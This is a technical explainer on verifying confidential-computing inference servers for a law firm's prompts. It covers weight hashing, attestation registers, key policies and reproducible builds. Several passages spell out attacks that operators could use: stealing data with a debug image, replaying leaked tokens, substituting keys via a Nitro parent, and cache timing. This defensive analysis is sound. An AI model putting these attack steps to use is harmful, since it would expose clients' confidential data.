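If the code contains a hash of the weights, changing the model still changes PCR0. To avoid this, the server can hash whatever weights it loads and include the result in the evidence. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes this for an open-source server with secret weights. The server puts the hash in a field of the processor's signed report, in an RTMR, or in a log that the Linux kernel keeps. The firm can trust the reported hash only if it has checked the server's measurement, because a malicious server could load one model and report the hash of another.

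Nitro and Confidential Space can both include such a digest in an attestation. A Nitro attestation document can carry data chosen by the software in the enclave. A Confidential Space workload can request a token with up to six nonces, which Google Cloud copies into the token unchanged. Nonces normally show that the token is fresh, but each can be up to 88 bytes long, which is enough for the 64 bytes of a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal. The server could send the firm's random number as one nonce and the weights' hash as another.

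A hash identifies a model only to someone who knows the expected hash. For open weights, the firm can download the file and compute the hash itself. For secret weights, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) suggests treating the model's name as an alias for one hash. The firm can then confirm that `legal-large` is the same model as last month, but not that it performs well. *Attestable Audit* also covers performance by using an auditor program to benchmark the weights inside a protected machine and tying the score to their hash.

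The check also has to cover everything that affects the model's output. Many companies customise a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. If a server hashes only the base model, the digest stays the same whichever adapter is loaded. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the digest covers both the base model and an adapter. The system computes it once at startup and reuses it in signed statements that tie each answer to the model, the input and the system prompt (the fixed instructions that precede the user's text).

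Hashing a file on disk isn't enough if the host can alter the file after the check. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) therefore ties approval to the base model and adapter in the machine's memory. The client and the adapter's owner each verify the same machine before the client sends its input and the owner releases the adapter's key. Checking the weights in memory matters especially for Confidential Containers, where weights may arrive on a volume that the host can change and the policy doesn't check.

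### Encryption is not a hash check

AWS has published a demonstration that runs MedGemma 4B, a medical language model, under llama.cpp in an enclave. AWS encrypts the weights and stores them outside the enclave. After starting, the enclave sends its attestation document to AWS's key management service, which releases the decryption key only if the PCRs match a policy.

This design keeps the weights secret from anyone outside the enclave, but AWS doesn't describe checking their hash. If the small company had permission to encrypt files under the same key, it could encrypt a different model, and the enclave would decrypt that one too. For the law firm, such a server belongs in the last row of the table unless its measured code checks which model it received.

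The demonstration also runs its enclave in debug mode so that readers can watch the startup logs. Anyone who adapts it should turn debug mode off and check that the key policy doesn't accept all-zero PCRs.

If the weights aren't checked, a substituted model can give worse answers or behave badly on certain inputs, even when the server's code is sound. The model usually can't send prompts anywhere by itself, because the server's code controls the network. But some file formats for weights, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when the server loads the file. An operator who chooses the weights could use that code to take over the measured server.

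### A prototype and its speed

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a Nitro prototype that loads weights after start and includes their hash in the signed evidence. It works in these steps:

1. The enclave creates a key pair and obtains an attestation document that contains the public key.
2. The model's owner checks the document and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them.
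3. The enclave decrypts the weights, hashes them, and runs a safety benchmark in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the benchmark can't interfere with the measurements.
4. The enclave publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the benchmark's code and its data.
5. When users later send prompts to a model, the enclave compares its hash with the published one and stops if they differ.

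The researchers used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B to save memory. Compressing a model changes its hash, so a firm that knows the hash of Meta's original can't use it to recognise the smaller file. To solve this, their protocol has an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the two hashes. The statement shows where the smaller model came from but doesn't show that it is as good as the original. The 4-bit version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the 16-bit version, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

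They measured speed in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary machine at the enclave's hourly price, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was 10% slower. It cost more than twice as much per token, mainly because it needs a larger parent instance. A 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes in the enclave but two and a half seconds on the GPU. These figures exclude loading, and copying the model into the enclave took up to two minutes.

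The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU, according to the table in Schnabl and colleagues' paper. They give the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary four-core machine. They expect larger parent instances to reduce the overhead by a factor of two to five, which would still leave the enclave far too slow and expensive for a busy inference service.

### Can an enclave use a GPU?

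AWS's documentation describes no way to give an enclave a GPU, though AWS never states outright that GPUs are unsupported. The launch command in AWS's manual assigns only CPUs and memory, and its FAQ describes isolation only for those two. The Linux kernel documentation describes only one communication device, the local connection to the parent. The hardware announcements that Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported on 1 December include new GPU machines and a new Nitro card, but no GPU support for enclaves.

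AWS supports some GPU machines as parent instances but excludes others, such as p6-b200. An enclave can therefore run on some machines with GPUs, but the GPU stays with the parent instance. If the server in the enclave sent its calculations to that GPU, the small company's administrators could read the data there.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* describes one workaround, a system called Slalom that disguises the numbers before sending part of the work to an untrusted processor and then verifies the results. AWS offers no equivalent for enclaves; its alternative is to attest the whole machine.

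### NitroTPM and attestable machine images

In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for whole EC2 instances, including those with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS, 2025). NitroTPM, AWS's vTPM, provides the evidence, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs it. The customer boots the instance from an attestable Amazon Machine Image (AMI), a disk image that comes with reference measurements covering all its contents.

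AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains which registers matter:

| Register | What it covers | What the law firm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 and PCR1 | Nominally the firmware and its data, but the values are constant | Nothing about the software |
| PCR4 | Every program the UEFI firmware runs at boot | Which image booted |
| PCR7 | The Secure Boot policy | Whose signature the firmware requires |
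| PCR12 | The command line passed to the boot program | Whether somebody changed the boot options |

AWS keeps PCR0 and PCR1 constant in NitroTPM documents so that it can update the earliest boot code, which it controls, without breaking customers' policies, much as Google keeps its firmware binary out of PCR 0. A firm used to Nitro Enclaves, where PCR0 identifies the entire boot file, could easily make the serious mistake of checking only PCR0 in a NitroTPM document. That policy would accept any software.

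PCR4 can cover a whole disk because an attestable AMI uses dm-verity, as Confidential Space does. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the kernel's command line holds the root hash of a read-only file system. The build tool packs the kernel and its boot data, including this command line, into one program, which the firmware measures into PCR4. The firm also needs PCR12 to confirm that nobody passed in a different command line.

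PCR4 therefore covers every weight if the author puts the model in this file system. The file doesn't have to be in memory at boot, and the server can load it onto the GPU. A new model requires a new AMI and a new PCR4. PCR7 can stay the same across updates, but then the firm also accepts old images signed with the same certificate. The author has to switch to a new certificate to exclude them.

Unlike an enclave, an EC2 instance allows logins unless the AMI's author removes that ability. The PCRs record the machine's state at boot, and later changes to the read-only system stay in memory until the next restart. An administrator who logged in could therefore alter the running server without changing any PCR. The law firm has to check that the AMI denies administrators access, and AWS provides a sample configuration for a machine isolated in this way.

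AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* lists software, drivers and boot processes among the things this evidence can prove. It doesn't mention the GPU, and AWS's register list has no entry for the GPU's identity or operating mode. The firm can identify the driver in the image but apparently not the firmware on the GPU.

### GPU claims in Confidential Space

Confidential Space supports GPUs through the confidential computing features built into Nvidia's H100. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes accelerators with such built-in support from designs that connect an ordinary accelerator to a protected processor.

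Google Cloud's *Deploy workloads* allows only a single H100 in an Intel TDX machine of type a3-highgpu-1g. The operator installs Nvidia's driver by setting the metadata variable `tee-install-gpu-driver` to true. The container image must include Nvidia's CUDA libraries, which the server uses to run calculations on the GPU, so the image digest covers them.

The operator can rent this machine only as a spot instance, which Google can reclaim at any time, or through flex-start, which lasts at most seven days. The small company would therefore have to restart its server regularly. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* also lists Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 with AMD SEV as available on demand, but only for ordinary confidential virtual machines, which lack Confidential Space's container claims.

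The attestation token reports the GPU in a group called `nvidia_gpu`:

| Claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `cc_mode` | `ON`, `OFF` or `DEVTOOLS` |
| `cc_feature` | Always `SPT`, for a single GPU |
| `hwmodel` | Always `GCP_NVIDIA_H100` |
| `driver_version` | The version of Nvidia's driver |
| `vbios_version` | The version of the GPU's boot firmware |
| `ueid` | A unique identifier for the GPU |
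| `l4_serial_number` | The serial number of a certificate in the GPU's chain |

In `DEVTOOLS` mode, the GPU behaves as it does in `ON` mode, but its security protections are off. A policy that rejects only `OFF` would therefore accept `DEVTOOLS`.

Google also cautions that `cc_mode` attests only the GPU driver, not the whole device. By itself, `ON` is therefore weak evidence about the hardware. The last five claims in the table are part of an entry for each attested GPU, so the firm should require that entry too. Google Cloud's policy language allows conditions such as these:

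```
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON" &&
has(assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus) &&
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus[0].vbios_version == "96.00.9F.00.01"
```

The last condition uses the firmware version from Google's example, and the firm would replace it with one it has approved. Requiring a particular `ueid` would be less practical, because a restarted machine may get a different GPU. Google Cloud says Intel Trust Authority also verifies the H100's evidence, so a firm that wants a second company to check the GPU can ask the operator to use it.

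None of these claims identifies the model in the GPU's memory. A token can show a genuine H100 with the right driver and firmware while the server runs weights nobody has checked. The firm still needs to include the weights in the image or have the measured server check their hash.

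## What must a relying party check before it trusts the evidence?

The law firm can have a cloud key management service (KMS) check the evidence, which suits stored documents. The firm encrypts its contracts, and the KMS decrypts them only for a machine with the right measurements. The firm's own software can also check the evidence before sending a prompt, which suits live questions to a model. With either method, the firm must know which measurements to expect.

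### An AWS key policy

In AWS, every encryption key has a key policy, a JSON document that states who may use the key and how. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes conditions that compare the PCR values in an attestation document with values in the policy. A strict statement for the firm's key could look like this, with shortened hashes and line numbers added:

```
1  "Effect": "Allow",
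2  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/inference"},
3  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
4  "Resource": "*",
5  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
6    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "7fb5c55b…",
7    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR1": "235c9e60…",
8    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR2": "0f0ac32c…"}}
```

- Line 1 grants a permission. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows.
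- Line 2 names the role of the small company's parent instance, whose credentials the enclave uses.
- Line 3 permits decryption and nothing else.
- Line 4 looks generous, but in a key policy the asterisk means only the key to which the policy belongs.
- Line 5 introduces the conditions and ignores the difference between upper- and lower-case letters.
- Lines 6 to 8 must all hold. PCR1 and PCR2 are included because moving bytes between the ramdisks doesn't change PCR0.

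AWS also publishes a sample policy that adds PCR3, PCR4 and PCR8. Copying the whole policy would be inconvenient for most services, because PCR4 changes with each new parent instance.

If a request has no valid attestation document, the conditions fail and KMS refuses it. If the conditions hold, KMS encrypts the reply with a public key from the document. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so neither the parent instance that carries the reply nor a thief who copied the document can read it.

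These conditions are useless if another statement allows decryption without them. If the firm creates a key without writing a policy, AWS supplies a default policy that gives the firm's whole account full access. AWS suggests changing that policy to allow everything except `kms:Decrypt`. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for mistakes, rates any enclave key that somebody can use without attestation as high severity.

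An administrator who can rewrite the policy can still remove the conditions, so the firm has to own the key. If the small company owned it, the conditions would protect against intruders in the parent instance but not against the company.

### A Google workload identity pool

Google Cloud uses a workload identity pool to admit software that proves its identity with a token from another service. In Google's *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, two banks each have a pool that compares the claims in a machine's attestation token with the bank's conditions. If the claims match, the machine gets an access token it can use to reach that bank's data.

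Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment* gives the commands for setting up a pool. Here are the important options, adapted to the image that lets the operator choose between two models:

```
1  --issuer-uri="https://confidentialcomputing.googleapis.com/"
2  --allowed-audiences="https://sts.googleapis.com"
3  --attribute-mapping="google.subject=assertion.submods.gce.instance_id,
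4      attribute.image_digest=assertion.submods.container.image_digest"
5  --attribute-condition="assertion.swname == 'CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE'
6      && 'STABLE' in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
7      && assertion.submods.container.env.MODEL_NAME == 'legal-large'"
```

A second command then gives matching machines permission to use the firm's key:

```
8  --member="principalSet://…/attribute.image_digest/sha256:4c1f…"
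9  --role=roles/cloudkms.cryptoKeyDecrypter
```

- Line 1 accepts only tokens from Google Cloud Attestation.
- Line 2 accepts only tokens meant for Google's token service, which performs the exchange.
- Line 3 gives each machine an identity within the pool, here its instance ID.
- Line 4 copies the image digest into an attribute for line 8 to test.
- Line 5 requires a Confidential Space operating system that passed Google's checks.
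- Line 6 requires a supported production image, which also excludes debug images.
- Line 7 fixes the one variable that the image's labels leave open to the operator.
- Line 8 selects machines that run the reviewed container.
- Line 9 lets those machines decrypt with the key but not manage it.

Line 5 is worth including because the value may not always be `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE`. Google Cloud says in one place that it is, but its list of claims also allows `GCE`. According to Intel, during a preview period Intel Trust Authority issued tokens even when a machine's measurements didn't match Google's reference values, and marked them `GCE`. Intel planned to stop issuing such tokens after the preview, but checking the claim takes little effort.

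The pool's conditions, in lines 5 to 7, don't include the container's digest, so keys that share the pool can be restricted to different images. But granting a role to the whole pool, instead of to one digest, admits any container that has the right `MODEL_NAME` and runs on a production image. A firm with only one approved image can prevent this by adding that image's digest to the pool's conditions.

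### Why Google recommends `STABLE`

Google attaches support attributes to each production image to show how current it is:

| Attribute | Meaning | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| `LATEST` | The newest image | One month |
| `STABLE` | Google supports the image and monitors it for vulnerabilities | Six months |
| `USABLE` alone | The image still works but has no support | No stated limit |
| `EXPERIMENTAL` | The image tests preview features and is unsuitable for production | Not stated |

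An image with `LATEST` also has `STABLE` and `USABLE`. Requiring `LATEST` would interrupt a long-running server, because the launcher fetches a new default token every hour. When Google releases a new image, the server's next token no longer contains `LATEST`, and the server loses access to the firm's key although nothing on the machine has changed. Google Cloud therefore recommends `STABLE`.

Google can also withdraw `STABLE` early if it discovers a critical vulnerability. The firm's policy would then reject the affected image without the firm having to edit the policy. Nitro has no equivalent, so if AWS finds a flaw in an enclave kernel, a key policy that lists that kernel's measurements keeps accepting the kernel until the firm removes them.

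Starting on 1 April 2027, Google will remove `STABLE` from images whose six-month support period has ended. Until then, older images can apparently keep it. For example, Google announced image 260400 on 29 April 2026, so its support ended around late October, but a policy that requires `STABLE` may still accept it until April 2027. A firm that wants a stricter limit now can also require a minimum `swversion`.

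After the change, the small company will have to move its server to a new image at least twice a year. Each time, it has to create a new virtual machine, because restarting the old one boots the image it was created with.

### A policy that forgets debug images

Pey and colleagues examined a version of Confidential Space in which the server runs at Google but the data and its key are in AWS. An AWS access policy then does the job of the identity pool. They warned that a policy without the `STABLE` condition could let the operator steal the data in a few steps:

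1. The operator starts the reviewed container on a debug image.
2. It logs in to the machine as root and copies the attestation token.
3. It presents the token to AWS. The `swname` and `image_digest` are both correct, so AWS grants access.

The reviewers found no existing control against this attack and asked Google for clearer guidance. This may be the most practical warning in the review, but it appears in the threat model and not among the 12 findings, which are all low-risk or informational. The reviewers presumably listed it separately because the mistake would be in a customer's policy and not in Google's software.

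Google's setup guide makes this mistake easier to make. Its troubleshooting instructions have both data owners remove the `STABLE` condition from their pools so that a debug image can pass. The next instructions cover deleting the demonstration, and the guide includes no step for restoring the condition. A firm that needs to debug a real service should create a separate pool and key for test data and leave the production policy unchanged.

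The AWS route is also limited because Google Cloud converts only some of the claims into the tags that AWS receives. The tags include the image digest, support attributes, project and zone, but not environment variables, command overrides or `dbgstat`. The firm therefore can't use an AWS policy to require `MODEL_NAME` to be `legal-large`. It needs an image whose labels forbid overrides, and it must use the support attributes to exclude debug machines. Google joins the support attributes into one string, such as `LATEST=STABLE=USABLE`, so the policy must search for `*STABLE*` instead of testing for an exact match.

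### When the firm verifies the evidence itself

For live prompts, the firm's own software can ask the server for evidence and check it before sending anything. Comparing the measurements is only part of the job:

| Check | Confidential Space token | Nitro attestation document | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Google's root certificate or published keys | AWS's root certificate | Forged evidence |
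| Expiry | `exp` | No expiry field, but a timestamp and dated certificates | Use of evidence from long ago |
| Audience | `aud` | No such field, but the enclave can add the firm's name as custom data | Reuse of evidence meant for another service |
| Nonce | `eat_nonce` | An optional nonce field | Replay of evidence from an earlier request |

The firm must check the signature first, because nothing else in the evidence is trustworthy without it. A Nitro document includes a chain of certificates that should lead to AWS's root certificate. Trail of Bits advises getting that root from a trusted source and checking its hash. If the firm accepted whatever root came with the document, the company could create its own root and sign any measurements it liked.

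Google Cloud offers two types of token, OIDC and PKI. To check an OIDC token, the relying party downloads Google's current public keys. A PKI token carries a chain of three certificates, which the relying party compares with a root certificate it saved earlier. PKI tokens are more private because the relying party contacts Google, and so reveals its IP address, less often.

The token's dates limit how long it can be used. Google's sample token expires one hour after it is issued. During that hour, anyone who obtains a copy could present it again, so the firm also needs the other two checks.

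The audience names the service for which the workload requested the token. Suppose the inference server also proves itself to a payment company. If the law firm didn't check the audience, a dishonest employee at the payment company could forward the token to the law firm and pretend to be the inference server. Google requires the workload to choose the audience. If a relying party could choose it, the payment company could ask for a token addressed to the law firm.

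The nonce shows that the token is fresh, provided the firm generates a new nonce for each request. Google gives the permitted length as 8 to 88 bytes on one page and 10 to 74 on another. A 32-byte number written as 64 hexadecimal digits fits both ranges.

Developers shouldn't copy Google's sample code without additions. The OIDC example checks the signature and dates but only prints the remaining claims, so the developer has to add checks for the audience, nonce and image digest. In the PKI example, which Google labels unofficial, a function named `isCertificateLifetimeValid` returns true when a certificate has expired. The example works because the surrounding code treats true as an error, but a developer who relied on the function's name and reused it elsewhere would accept expired certificates.

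### Tying the evidence to the connection

A fresh nonce doesn't show who is at the other end of the connection. The small company could put an ordinary computer between the firm and the confidential machine. This computer would pass the firm's nonce to the confidential machine, return the genuine token, and then read the firm's prompts.

Google recommends channel binding to prevent this:

1. The firm opens an encrypted TLS connection that should end inside the confidential machine.
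2. The firm and the server each derive the same value from that connection's secret keys.
3. The server requests a token with this value as the nonce.
4. The firm compares the nonce in the token with the value it derived itself.

If a computer sits between the firm and the server, there are two TLS connections with different keys. The server derives its value from one connection and the firm from the other, so the values don't match.

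A Nitro enclave can do much the same by putting the public key of its TLS certificate in the attestation document. The firm then checks that its TLS connection uses that key. The connection must end inside the enclave, because if it ended on the parent instance, the company could read the prompts.

### A token that worked outside its machine

Pey and colleagues tested what happens when a token leaves the machine that requested it. On production machines, they ran containers built to leak their tokens. They then sent a copied token to Google's token service from a computer outside Google's cloud and received an access token valid for 3,087 seconds. In Google's demonstration setup, they could exchange this for a second access token belonging to an account with permission to decrypt the users' data.

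They classed this as an informational finding with low impact and low exploitability. The attack requires a leaked token, and a reviewed server doesn't need to send its token anywhere. On a shared inference server, though, a bug could leak it. The launcher stores the default token in a file that the container can read, so an attacker could get it through a flaw that lets a customer read arbitrary files, without taking over the server.

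The reviewers suggested that Google accept a token only from the IP address of the machine that obtained it. This would stop a thief using a different address, but it may not stop the operator, who controls the machine's network and might be able to send requests from the same address.

Nonces would help more. The default token is issued without a random challenge, so a copy works as well as the original. If the firm verified the evidence itself and chose a new nonce for each connection, a copied token would contain the wrong nonce. Channel binding would also make the token useless on any other connection.

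Neither check protects against an attacker who can run code inside the server. The attacker could request a new token from the launcher with any nonce, including one derived from the attacker's own connection to the firm. The checks rely on the measured program to request tokens only for its own connections.

### Can an outsider reproduce the expected value?

The firm needs an expected PCR0 or image digest to compare with the evidence. If the small company supplies both the server and the expected value, a match shows only that the company is running what it said it would run. The firm can connect the value to the source code it reviewed by rebuilding the image from that code and comparing the results. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes.

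Ordinary builds usually aren't reproducible, because they record the time and download the latest versions of their dependencies. For example, the build file in Google's setup guide starts from `golang:latest` and `alpine:latest` and fetches further libraries without naming versions. Somebody who repeated the build a few months later would probably get a different digest from identical source code. The guide tells all parties to audit the finished image as well as the source, but a compiled program is much harder to audit than source code.

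Nitro adds AWS's prebuilt boot files to the problem, which Trail of Bits couldn't reproduce from AWS's source code in 2024.

AWS has since published a method that gives a repeatable PCR0. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security*, written with the digital-asset company Fireblocks, applies it to a cryptographic library:

1. The build file identifies its Ubuntu base image by hash and names exact versions of five packages.
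2. A build tool called Kaniko creates the container image and sets all timestamps to zero. The image ID should always be `1e2a520c…`.
3. Version 1.4.2 of `nitro-cli`, running in a container that is also fixed by hash, converts the image into an EIF. PCR0 should always be `fac540c3…`.

These values are for Intel and AMD processors. A build for AWS's ARM processors has a different PCR0, `2fd0457a…`, so the firm must know which type of processor the company uses.

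The recipe pins the five packages but not their dependencies, and Ubuntu's servers may stop offering old versions, so it could later fail or give a different result. It also installs `nitro-cli` with AWS's prebuilt kernel and `init`. Everyone who follows the recipe gets the same PCR1, even though nobody has shown that those files were built from AWS's published source.

Some companies close that gap by replacing AWS's boot files or tools. Turnkey, which runs its service in enclaves, builds its own kernel with StageX, a Linux distribution designed for reproducible builds. StageX starts from a few hundred bytes of machine instructions and builds every later tool from source, so nobody has to trust a prebuilt compiler. Several parties sign the resulting kernel. Turnkey says that its EIFs are identical whoever builds them, and that AWS's own development kit can't achieve this. AWS's recipe is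 consistent with that claim, because it reproduces only the packaging of prebuilt boot files.

*Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* describes the tools that the British bank Monzo built and released for producing identical EIFs. Marlin replaced `nitro-cli` with a build process based on Nix and offers templates for other developers.

An outsider can reproduce a Nitro PCR0 from source if the author has designed the build to be reproducible. The same techniques work for a Confidential Space container, where the image ID is easier to match than the digest. But a server that uses a GPU includes Nvidia's CUDA libraries, parts of which Nvidia distributes only in compiled form. The outsider can confirm that it has the same copies as everyone else but can't rebuild them. It also can't check a rebuild of Google's operating system against the Confidential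 Space token, because the token contains no hash of that system.

Most law firms won't build software, so they could rely on an auditor, or on several outsiders who rebuild the image independently and publish the results. AWS proposes public and private notaries to distribute expected measurements. It also describes running the build inside an enclave to protect it from an attacker who has taken over the build servers.

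### Pinning a hash or a signer

Instead of listing exact hashes, the firm can accept any software with a particular signature:

| | Exact hash | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclaves | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 | PCR8 |
| Confidential Space | `image_digest` | `image_signatures` |
| When the author releases an update | The firm has to approve it first | The update works immediately |
| When an old release turns out to be unsafe | The firm deletes its hash | The operator can still run it |
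| If somebody steals the signing key | No effect | The thief can approve any software |

In Confidential Space, this condition accepts an image if at least one of its signatures comes from the approved key:

```
['ECDSA_P256_SHA256:91ab…'].exists(f, f in
  assertion.submods.container.image_signatures.map(
    s, s.signature_algorithm + ':' + s.key_id))
```

The check lists the pairs of signing methods and key fingerprints in the token, then looks for the approved pair. If the firm trusts several signers, it can approve more pairs.

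For Nitro, AWS recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3, the parent's role, because a policy with these two values still works when the image and the parent instance change. This suits a company protecting its own data, since it controls the signing key and the role. It would be a poor choice for the law firm if the small company signs its own releases, because the small company could sign a version that saves prompts, run it under the same role, and satisfy the policy. Requiring a particular signer helps the firm only if the signer is someone other than the small company, such as an auditor who reviews each release.

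An auditor's signature doesn't retire old releases. Nitro offers a partial remedy. An EIF won't start after its certificate expires, so short-lived certificates, such as the 20-day one in AWS's example, would retire old versions automatically. But each new certificate changes PCR8, so the firm has to update its policy each time and loses much of the convenience for which it chose PCR8. In Confidential Space, the auditor can retire old releases by switching to a new key, and the firm then replaces the fingerprint in its policy.

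Exact hashes are manageable for a single inference server with a release every few weeks. AWS lets a condition list several acceptable values, so the firm can add the new release's measurements before the company updates the server and delete the old ones afterwards. During the changeover, the operator can't combine the old kernel with the new application, because that combination has its own PCR0, which isn't on the list.

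## What can the operator still do, and how far must the cloud provider be trusted?

Even if the law firm accepts only the exact hashes of one release and makes every other check on the evidence, the small company still decides when the server runs, how many copies exist and which messages reach it, because it owns the cloud account. The cloud provider has even more power because it built the system that produces the evidence.

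### Powers that no measurement removes

The operator can stop the server in the middle of an answer. Trail of Bits doesn't treat this as an attack on a Nitro enclave, because a parent instance can always shut its enclaves down. The operator can also start the server with too little memory or too few processors.

The operator can also start 20 servers from one image, all with equally valid attestation evidence. This is harmless if the server keeps no data between prompts. But if it locks a customer's account after five wrong passwords and keeps the count in memory, an attacker with 20 copies gets 100 guesses, and restarting a server resets its count.

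The operator may still be able to roll back the count after the server saves it outside the machine. A Nitro enclave loses its data when it shuts down, and AWS provides no ready-made way to seal data so that only the same software can reopen it. The server has to encrypt the count and give it to the parent instance, which can later return an older version that still decrypts correctly. To detect this, the server needs a counter on a service that the operator can't roll back.

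The company can send its own server any prompt or file, including one that exploits a bug. Pey and colleagues found in 2025 that Confidential Space's production image still contained Python, SSH and other tools that an intruder could use to open a remote shell or copy data out. The container's root user was also the machine's root user, and AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do, was enabled but had no rules to apply. The reviewers rated these problems low-risk. For a container escape, they reasoned that the machine runs only one container, so an intruder who controls that container already has the confidential data. Trail of Bits similarly advises treating a breach of any component of a Nitro enclave as a breach of the whole enclave.

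Encryption hides the content of the firm's messages but not their timing or size. If the server streams its answer a token at a time, the packet sizes can reveal the length of each token. The author can make these lengths harder to infer by padding messages and sending tokens in batches, though this slows the response somewhat.

A Nitro parent can time an enclave's operations unusually well because both run on the same physical server. Trail of Bits therefore warns enclave developers not to count on network delays to blur the parent's measurements. The parent and the enclave may also share an L3 cache, a fast memory that serves all the cores in a NUMA node. A program on the parent might work out which memory addresses the enclave is using by timing its own use of that cache. Trail of Bits calls the danger debatable but cites research that found such attacks feasible in public clouds. Giving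 the enclave a whole NUMA node would prevent these cache attacks, but no PCR records which processors the enclave has, so the developer would have to add that information to the evidence.

### Two network paths

A Nitro enclave has no network card. Its only link to the outside is a local socket to the parent instance, which relays all messages and can drop, delay or misdirect any of them.

A Confidential Space machine has its own network connection, but the operator configures the virtual network around it. The operator can block traffic with firewall rules. According to Google Cloud, the operator can also route the machine's connections to the image registry or the attestation service through a router it controls. The launcher encrypts and authenticates these connections, so the operator can interrupt them but can't read them or alter them undetected.

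The operator's firewall does not protect the firm in either system, because the operator decides whether a flawed server can send prompts to an outside address.

Google Cloud publishes a table of the ways an operator could attack Confidential Space. For Nitro, the nearest counterpart is Trail of Bits' survey of the enclave's attack surface. The main routes compare as follows:

| Route | Confidential Space | Nitro Enclaves |
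|---|---|---|
| Disks | The operator can alter what the machine reads and copy what it writes, for instance with a snapshot. Integrity checks catch most alterations, and encryption makes the copies unreadable. | The enclave has no disk. The server has to protect anything it stores through the parent. |
| Metadata | The operator controls the values, including startup scripts. The image ignores those scripts, and labels limit many other settings. | The boot file holds the initial settings. The parent can choose any that the server requests later. |
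| Network | The operator can intercept or block connections. | The parent relays all traffic. |
| Remote login | Google turns off SSH and the agents that could add login keys or install packages. | The parent can reach only the programs that listen on the local socket. |

The operator might also target the clock, because a server whose clock runs behind might accept an expired certificate. By default, a Nitro enclave gets its time from the hypervisor, so the parent instance can't change it.

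### A parent that edits the enclave's requests

The relay matters most when the enclave requests a key from AWS KMS. Trail of Bits pointed out in August 2026 that the attestation document isn't tied to the rest of the request. KMS accepts documents up to five minutes old and ignores their nonce field. During those five minutes, the parent can attach a copied document to its own requests. KMS encrypts the replies for the enclave, so the parent can't read them, but it can deliver them to the enclave at the wrong time.

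A parent that alters traffic can do more damage by giving the enclave a key that the parent chose. The attestation document contains the enclave's public key, so the parent can encrypt its chosen key for the enclave and present the result as the reply from KMS. If the server then uses that key to encrypt summaries of the firm's contracts, the company can read them.

To prevent this, the enclave itself must open the encrypted connection to KMS and accept only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority. The enclave's author builds that authority's certificate into the boot file, where PCR0 covers it. Trail of Bits also recommends building in the full identifier of the right key, so that the parent can't substitute another. The attestation document has no field for these precautions, so the firm or its auditor must check the source code for them.

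### AWS as the root of trust

AWS wrote the hypervisor that measures the enclave and signs the result. No second company takes part, so nobody could contradict a false measurement.

AWS's main defence is a host design that lets nobody log in. AWS (2026) also describes separate hardware for storage and networking, called Nitro Cards, and a security chip that protects against unauthorised firmware changes. If these descriptions are accurate, a single dishonest employee would find it hard to interfere. The protections do less to restrain AWS as a company, which could write a different hypervisor, for example under a government order. No PCR covers the hypervisor, so the law firm wouldn't see the change.

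NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's design for AWS and reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine AWS's security claims, but a design review can't show a customer which hypervisor is running today. Trail of Bits examined enclaves from the customer's side and assumed that the hypervisor behaves correctly.

Using KMS means trusting AWS again. Trail of Bits thinks KMS most likely decrypts incoming connections outside the tamper-resistant hardware that holds the keys, which would in theory let an AWS insider alter requests. AWS Support can also restore a key's default policy, even if the owner has forbidden all policy changes. Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS verifies the identity of the person requesting the reset. For a firm that owns its key, the risk is that an impostor persuades AWS Support to reset the policy.

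### Google as the root of trust

With AMD SEV, all the evidence comes from Google's own firmware and vTPM. Google Cloud describes the vTPM's measurements as "software-attested", unlike those that AMD's newer SEV-SNP and Intel TDX take in hardware. Its threat model for Confidential Space also excludes attacks on Google Cloud, such as an escape from a neighbouring virtual machine.

SEV's second weakness is that it encrypts memory but doesn't fully protect it from alteration. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that a malicious hypervisor can rearrange the guest's memory or restore its old contents. So Confidential Space on AMD SEV requires about as much trust in Google as Nitro Enclaves requires in AWS.

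Intel TDX with Intel Trust Authority divides the trust between two companies. Evidence passes through these steps:

1. Intel's TDX module reports the measurement registers and authenticates the report with a key that only that processor has.
2. Another Intel program on the same server, the quoting enclave, signs the report so that outsiders can check it.
3. Intel Trust Authority checks the signature and confirms that nobody has revoked the processor's certificate.
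4. It downloads reference values and policies, checks Google's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements.
5. If everything matches, Intel signs the token.

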